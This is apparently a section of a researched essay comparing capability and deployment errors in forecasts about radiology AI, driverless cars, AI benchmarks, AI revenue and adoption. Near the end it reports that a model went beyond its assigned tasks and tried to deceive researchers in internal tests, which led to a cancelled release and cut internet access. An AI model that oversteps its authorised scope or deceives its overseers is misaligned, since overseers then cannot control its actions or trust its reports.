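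The coal topic in the table has no such word. It forecast only that power stations burning gas made from coal would be in practical use by 2005. Utilities in the Netherlands and the United States had been running such plants since the mid-1990s with public subsidies, but few others ordered one because ordinary coal plants were cheaper. The 2009 panels marked the topic as not true and gave cost as the reason. The forecast was correct if "practical use" means that such a power station existed anywhere, a deployment error if it means that utilities chose to build them, and a capability error if it means that they could compete with ordinary plants. The record of the 1992 survey does not show which meaning the experts had in mind when they chose the date, and different experts may have meant different things.

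## Driverless cars and automated radiology

During the 2010s a leading AI researcher forecast that software would soon read medical scans better than doctors, and carmakers forecast that cars would soon drive themselves. Most of these forecasts were for 2021 or earlier. People now use both technologies, but neither does everything the forecasters expected. Clinical trials and regulators' figures show how well each one works and how widely people use it, so the delay can be roughly divided between capability and deployment.

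### Hinton's forecast and his advice

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, were like the cartoon coyote who has already run off the cliff. He was talking about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on examples. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes him as saying that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added that "it might be ten years". Many accounts, including Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, quote only the five years. The shorter forecast was for 2021 and the longer one for 2026.

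The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether networks could learn to read scans, but hospitals' need for radiologists also depended on law, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's job. The prediction could be wrong only about capability, while the advice also assumed rapid deployment.

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He has also said that he underestimated the time by about a factor of three (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*), which would move his five-year forecast from 2021 to 2031.

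### Trials in breast screening

The best evidence on performance comes from breast screening, because programmes X-ray large numbers of apparently healthy women and later learn which had cancer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, two read those that scored 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

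| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, whole trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, notes that the first difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052) and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading. The drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, since the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no worse on that measure.

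MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it did not test whether software beats radiologists. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer by using software as an independent reader whose results the radiologists could not see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that among 55,581 women screened in 2021 and 2022, the software by itself flagged 246 cancers that the programme later confirmed, and the two radiologists together flagged 250. A meeting of radiologists still decided which of the flagged women to call back. On this one task, software had roughly caught up with a pair of radiologists by Hinton's earlier date, but it had not clearly passed them.

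Results have held up outside trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers without calling back more women. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the difference may reflect which examinations they used it for.

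### Why accuracy fell at new hospitals

Most radiology software was first shown to be accurate on a test set of old scans with known diagnoses, often from the hospital that supplied the training data. In 2022, Alice Yu and colleagues reviewed 86 deep-learning programs and found that 81% did worse on scans from other hospitals, and nearly a quarter did substantially worse.

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed one reason a network can be less accurate at a new hospital. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it would rank a scan with pneumonia above one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.82 on scans from a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one training hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other, and the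 network could tell the two hospitals' images apart almost every time. It could therefore score well on their scans partly by recognising the hospital, which did not help it detect pneumonia in scans from elsewhere.

Mammography software has worked better in new settings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested a commercial product on Norwegian screening records. The product scored 0.928, about the same as two other commercial products and a program trained on Norwegian data. The study suggests that software used alone may be close to the best it can do. The newer version gave its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% for the older one. It did no better on the cancers that appeared between screenings, and gave its top score to fewer than half of them.

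Few other radiology tasks have evidence as good as that for breast screening. Most products look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. A Spanish radiologist told Xataka that for emergency X-rays of the chest and bones, AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist. Hinton's prediction was therefore a capability error on both of his dates if it covered all scans, but nearly right if success in breast screening is enough to fulfil it.

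### Use of AI and demand for radiologists

Regulators have not held AI radiology products back much. By February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology (Eadicicco, 2026, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

No one has a reliable count of the radiology departments that use AI. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used it. In a European survey published in 2024, the figure was 48%, up from 20% in 2018, but only 572 radiologists answered, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. In a late 2024 survey of 43 large American health systems, 90% had installed at least one imaging AI tool in at least one clinic.

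Demand for radiologists has risen. Gans reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay that year was $520,000, or $571,000 according to the survey in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez). The United States had about 37,500 radiologists in 2023, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5% growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, against 3% for all jobs. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortfall in 2024 at 29%. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of 600 staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these are technologists who operate the scanners, and Hinton was not discussing their jobs.

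If American programmes had followed Hinton's advice and admitted nobody from 2017, they would have lost the five classes that finished between 2022 and 2026, since training takes about five years after medical school. At roughly 1,100 people a class, that is 5,500 radiologists, or 15% of the total.

Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans. They spend the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scan a patient needs, so even software that read every scan perfectly would leave about two-thirds of their work. If AI cut all reading by 44%, the reduction achieved in MASAI, it would save about 15% of a radiologist's working time. Growth of 3% a year in the number of scans would offset that saving in under six years.

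Liability also keeps a doctor involved, as it did with MYCIN. A fault in a program can harm patients in every hospital that uses it, not just one radiologist's patients, so insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis. American law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram, and the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of diagnostic software. In 2022, however, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that reports on some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

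Payment can affect the adoption of a technology more than performance does. In 2002 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying extra for an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2012 radiologists used it for over four-fifths of American mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without it and found no gain in accuracy. Hospitals get no such fee for most newer products, so these have to pay for themselves by saving time.

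### Promises of driverless cars

Companies were much more specific about cars than Hinton was about scans:

| Made | By | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | True in part of Phoenix from 2020 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Not done by then |
| 2017 | General Motors | Large driverless taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Small service from 2022, since closed |
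| 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models on sale | 2020 | None |
| 2019 | Musk | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | First rides in 2025, with an employee in the car |
| 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced taxis without a steering wheel | 2021 | Ford closed the project in 2022 |
| 2016 | BMW | Fully autonomous car in series production | 2021 | None |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Driverless cars carry most Lyft passengers | 2021 | Nearly all still have human drivers |
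| 2018 | Waymo | Enough cars for a million rides a day | About 2022 | About 70,000 a day in 2026 |

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018 with an employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it opened driverless rides to the public in an area of about 50 square miles. This was the first such service for paying passengers. Phoenix has wide roads and little rain, and Arizona placed few requirements on companies that tested there. Cruise, owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, at first only at night and in part of the city.

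By December 2026 Waymo served 15 American markets and had given more than 500,000 paid rides a week that year, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) puts its fleet at 4,488 vehicles. That is about 16 rides per car per day. In September, about 70% of the cars were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, based on the city figures in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

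Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest operator in China. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 and had a presence in 30 cities, some of them only test sites (杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*). Waymo drove 54 million kilometres in California alone in the same quarter.

These services are still small. Uber handles roughly 270 million trips and deliveries a week, more than 500 times Waymo's total. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

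### Rare events

A car can handle nearly everything it meets and still be unfit to drive alone, because the remaining situations are rare, varied and sometimes dangerous. Engineers cannot easily collect examples of them to train on, and it takes enormous distances to show that the car copes. Americans die in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse:

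miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Simulation is one way round this. Baidu says its new simulator can generate 100,000 kilometres of driving a day (The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*). At that rate it would take twelve years to reach 275 million miles, so the benefit has to come from generating many rare situations rather than from covering distance. A simulator is only useful for situations it can reproduce realistically.

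Flooding and roadworks show the problem. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a first remedy, kept them away from places where floods were likely (Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*).

Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025 and stopped them on 19 May 2026, after thirteen incidents in which its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area (Libertatea's *Waymo cheamă în service 4.000 de robotaxi-uri din cauza problemelor pe autostradă*). The rides resumed at the end of July. Between 1 October and 9 November the cars entered closed lanes in eleven more incidents, and California banned them from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways across the country.

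In May Waymo said its cars went through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they went through them at least 400,000 times in those forty days and made the reported mistake about once in 36,000 passes. The error rate on freeways was probably much higher, because most of those zones were on ordinary streets. A failure this rare was still enough to close a whole class of road to the service.

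### Safety compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash record looks much better than human drivers'. In spring 2026 the company claimed 13 times fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 170 million miles. *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) applies the same figure to all crashes that cause injury. Baidu's chief executive says Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times as good as human drivers' (*Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, Gasgoo, 2026).

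Both claims come from the companies, which also choose where and when their cars drive. Insurance claims are a better check. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in the same areas. California's regulator counts every contact, however minor, and its figures show 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in seven quarters (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

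The evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries is therefore fairly strong, but 170 million miles is too few to show whether it also causes fewer deaths. Crash counts also miss some failures. The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions, and federal investigators are examining cases in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, most of them after an update that was supposed to prevent it (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). People also still help the cars. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times in that quarter, or about four times per 100 rides.

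### Permits and suspensions

California has withdrawn permission for driverless cars mainly after failures on the road. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it judged that the company had withheld information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. The freeway ban of 2026 also followed such failures.

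Regulators gave permission within months or a few years where the cars performed well. In August 2023 California let Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco, and in August 2026 it approved service across 18 counties. Regulation alone therefore explains little of the delay. More of it comes from the time Waymo needs to buy and equip cars, test them in each city and find enough riders. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 48% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may be growing faster than demand.

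### Years lost to each error

Whether a forecast made a capability error or a deployment error depends on how much it is taken to predict. Zimmer's forecast could mean only that driverless cars would carry paying passengers around a dense city, or that they would take any trip a Lyft driver would. Hinton's could cover one kind of scan or all of them.

| Forecast | Delay by the end of 2026 | Easy threshold | Hard threshold |
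|---|---|---|---|
| Brin: ordinary people can ride, 2017 | 3 years, to 2020 | 3 capability, 0 deployment | Does not apply |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides, 2021 | At least 5 years | 1–3 capability, at least 2–4 deployment | At least 5 capability |
| Hinton: software reads scans in place of radiologists, 2021 | At least 5 years | 0–1 capability, at least 4 deployment | At least 5 capability |

For cars, capability probably accounts for two to four of the first five years of delay. City driving was dependable enough for paying passengers by 2022 or 2023, but Waymo has expanded slowly since then partly to find out whether the cars could cope, and the freeway failures show that they could not yet take every trip. The delay will keep growing. Waymo's rides rose tenfold in the two years to May 2026, and at that pace it would reach a million rides a day in late 2028, about six years late. Its California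 rides in September were only 8% above their April peak, so it will probably take longer.

For radiology, the easy threshold reverses the answer, because nearly all the delay in automating mammogram reading is in deployment. Software has been able to read mammograms about as well as radiologists since 2021 or 2022, but screening programmes still rely on radiologists. Some of that delay was justified, because the MASAI trial did not report its results on cancers found between screenings until 2026. For reading all types of scan, the whole delay so far is in capability, and nobody can yet measure the deployment lag that will follow.

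## Forecasts since 2020 of what AI systems can do and how much they are used

Since 2022 several organisations have also collected numerical forecasts, with deadlines, about general AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which do more kinds of work than driverless cars or scan-reading software. Many of those deadlines have passed. The forecasts of capability mostly concern *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. There are far fewer forecasts of use, and they mostly concern revenue and numbers of users. Several are company targets that became public only through press reports.

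### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on risks to humanity. Its 169 participants were specialists in the subjects covered and *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what AI systems then achieved:

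| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate every new technology. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 10,000 tonnes. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

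The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. But a reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the best earlier models had solved one each. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the 14% that experts expected for 2026. The forecast was clearly wrong on the question as worded, but the result is weaker evidence about how fast programming ability grew.

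The panel's next test used *time horizons*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete a given share of the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. That was already more than four-fifths of the growth the median expert expected over eight months.

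The median expert also expected AI systems to first reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. In 2025 METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months, and at that pace they would reach eight hours in early 2027. The trend could slow, but it would have to slow a great deal for the 2030 forecast to be right.

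Some forecasters did much better. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of a website called AI Digest, forecast that year's results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
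| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of these forecasters were early in an AI career, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were too high only on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because of faults in the benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had thought that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty and was puzzled that the result was lower than forecast.

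Accuracy over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over twenty. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions was also unrelated to people's views about long-term risk.

### Scenarios

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. Early the next year, its writers checked its claims about 2025. They measured the pace of progress, with 1 meaning events moved as fast as in the story. For example, the leading company's valuation in the story rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI's took about six, a pace of one third.

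AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, averaging across categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the graders thought this gave the subject too much weight. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who seems to be one of the graders wrote that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were roughly on track, which would raise the overall figure.

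The writers graded their own predictions and were generous with the qualitative ones, most of which they judged to be on pace. The numerical predictions are easier to check. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5%. The slowest measure was *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the writing of research software, which moved at only 17% of the expected pace. Most of that shortfall came from the writers lowering their estimate of how useful AI had been at the start. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI agents would "struggle to get widespread usage" in 2025.

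Other bold forecasts will soon reach their target dates. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted general AI by 2027, and finds three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that "powerful AI", which it compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher put the chance of this at about 6%.

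### Why experts were too slow and scenario writers too fast

A benchmark score lies between 0 and 100%, and it tends to follow the same S-shaped curve as the diffusion of a technology. On a logistic curve, going from 1 to 5 problems solved out of 15 takes as long as going from 5 to almost 12. A forecaster who sees a model solve 1 problem in 15 and predicts a small gain each year will therefore be far too low within a year or two. The 2025 survey respondents allowed for this, and several of those who explained their SWE-bench forecast mentioned the steep part of the curve.

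Scenario writers face a different difficulty, because a story needs a single date for each event. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI will automate programming within five years, with a long tail of later dates. If the delay follows a log-normal distribution with a spread of 0.7, the most likely date is three years away, and there is a 24% chance that the event happens by then. A story that follows the most likely course at each step will therefore place events earlier than its author's median dates.

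Eli Lifland, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, describes a related trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to test. He says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later, to 2028.

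The two groups were also forecasting different things. The expert panel forecast test scores, whereas *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up real research, which involves far more than passing tests. If AI systems improved quickly on benchmarks but slowly at the work those benchmarks are meant to represent, that could explain why each forecast was wrong in the direction it was.

### Dates for general AI

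Since 2020, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, have predicted when somebody will announce the first general AI system. The typical forecast in 2020 was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. In those last nineteen months models passed one difficult benchmark after another, but the predicted wait held steady at a little over six years, much as it did for fusion.

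The question's wording partly explains this. The system must average 90% on the MMLU exam questions, which the best models now do or nearly do. It must also pass a two-hour conversation test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, and direct a robot that assembles a detailed model car from its instructions. Higher scores on written tests do not bring the date closer if the robot task is the last condition to be met.

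Expert surveys, by contrast, have shifted consistently towards earlier dates, according to Sarma and colleagues. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, their median year is 2050. Their definition requires an AI system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It therefore includes reliability and price, which test scores leave out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

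### Forecasts of revenue and users

A fair test of deployment forecasts needs predictions made in advance. *Annualised* revenue in this table is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year.

| Forecast | Due | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | End of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the leading company | End of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
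| OpenAI: people using ChatGPT each week | End of 2025 | 1 billion | About 1 billion by the end of July 2026 |
| Anthropic: annualised revenue | End of 2026 | $20–26 billion | About $68 billion by the third quarter |
| AI Digest survey: Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | End of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

Even people who expected very rapid progress underestimated what customers would pay. The survey gave respondents a starting figure that was some months old, but this explains only part of the underestimate. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far below the result.

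Reuters reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was targeting revenue of $20 billion in its base case and $26 billion in its best case. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists the company's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter. That quarter's annualised rate of about $68 billion exceeds the $55 billion that *AI 2027* has the leading company reach in 2026.

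Revenue is an imperfect measure of use. Anthropic charges customers mostly for the computing they consume, and a programming agent that works for hours consumes far more than a person asking questions. Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, but more than 11,900 had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, much of it from accounting changes in the value of its financing. Its operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million. It has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which makes sense only if sales keep growing.

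OpenAI overestimated how quickly ChatGPT would gain users, which was a deployment error because the product plainly worked. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, twice as many as in February, but growth then slowed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and several monthly sales targets in 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives 900 million weekly users in late February and more than a billion active users on 31 July, though the later figure covers all OpenAI's products. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) puts the delay at seven months and attributes it to competition and complaints about the GPT-5 model. Google's Gemini had 950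 million monthly users by then, so many of the people OpenAI had counted on were using another company's AI.

### Firms and productivity

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. In early 2024, 5.4% were using it and 6.6% expected to be using it by the autumn. About 6% were using it that autumn, so the increase was roughly half what firms had expected. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the reported share. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% over an eight-month period spanning 2025 and 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

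*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenue above $1 billion were extending AI agents across the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Among all respondents, 37% saw some effect on operating profit, the same as the year before.

Individual tasks show much clearer gains. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that found increases in output of 14 to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. Yet Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% and the number of software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. A simple model reproduces this gap. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, AI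 makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then the same team finishes 30% more releases:

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8) ≈ 1.30

The model does not explain the missing downloads. Users have limited time, and the extra programs may be ones that few people wanted.

Programmers have also misjudged their own gains from AI. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They expected AI tools to cut the time by 24%, and the economists METR consulted expected 39%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%. METR has since said that newer tools probably do speed programmers up. But the tools in the trial performed worse than these forecasts required, so this was a capability error, even though the same models scored well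 on programming benchmarks.

### The gap between a test score and a usable product

Much of what looks like slow adoption has the same cause. The best-known figure for a model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. For the Mythos preview METR put this at 16 hours or more, but at 80% success the horizon was only 3.1 hours. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

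P(success on a task of length h) = 1 / (1 + (h / H)^b)

Here H is the 50% horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With H at 16 hours and an 80% success rate at 3.1 hours, b is about 0.84. The curve then reaches 99% success only for tasks of about four minutes. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and faulty tasks in the test would make the model look less reliable than it is. But if H is actually above 16 hours, as METR suspects, the 99% horizon is even shorter.

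Users need less reliability from AI when the work is easy to check. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, the AI succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the result fails the check, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with AI is c + (1 − p) × h, so AI saves time only when c is less than p × h. For a three-hour task, the check has to take under 2.4 hours at 80% success and under 1.5 hours at 50%. A programmer can often run automatic tests in minutes, which may be why programming has brought in so much AI revenue. A lawyer who must reread every cited case may need most of the three hours.

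The calculation also assumes that the check catches every error. Uncaught errors accumulate, so an agent that does each step correctly 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. If a company won't let such an agent pay its invoices unsupervised, the delay is due to the agent's limited capability. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose research problems are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely involve several things going on at once, unlike real AI research.

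Price also affects the threshold for adoption. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, scored 5.2 points more than its September predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A firm that found the September model too expensive for some job could find the new one affordable ten weeks later, without changing its workflow or its opinion of AI.

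### Models held back in 2026

In 2026 AI companies also limited the use of models that worked. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after rating it "Critical" for hacking on its own risk scale, which means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The company gave a small group of testers the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A forecast that any customer could use these abilities in 2026 would be a deployment error, because OpenAI had them and chose not to sell them.

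OpenAI's next model is harder to classify. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped a launch planned for October and that, in internal tests, the model had gone beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". If the threshold is skill at the work, the model had probably reached it and OpenAI withheld it. If the threshold requires an agent that does only what customers have authorised, the model fell short, and the cancellation was a capability failure that OpenAI found before release. The second threshold is better for most forecasts of AI doing office work, since few employers would accept a worker who ignores the limits of the job.

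OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only about seven weeks after the cancellation became public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rates Astra Critical for hacking as well, and it is the company's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards may interfere with some security testing, so legitimate testers may be unable to use an ability that the model has.

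## Which kind of error matters more for forecasts of advanced AI

Which kind of error matters more depends on how many people have to use AI before the forecast event can happen. Economic growth speeds up only after millions of firms change how they work, which can happen long after the technology is ready, so a forecast of faster growth can be wrong even if the technology arrives on time. A forecast of automated research inside an AI company will be wrong mainly if the software is not good enough, because only that company has to use it.

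The older cases mostly fit this claim. Navies adopted reactors for their submarines despite the cost, while shipping companies had little reason to buy nuclear freighters. The Moon is an exception, because continued trips there required only that the American government keep using its 1960s rockets, and it stopped. An outcome that needs a single user can therefore happen sooner, but that user can also prevent it.

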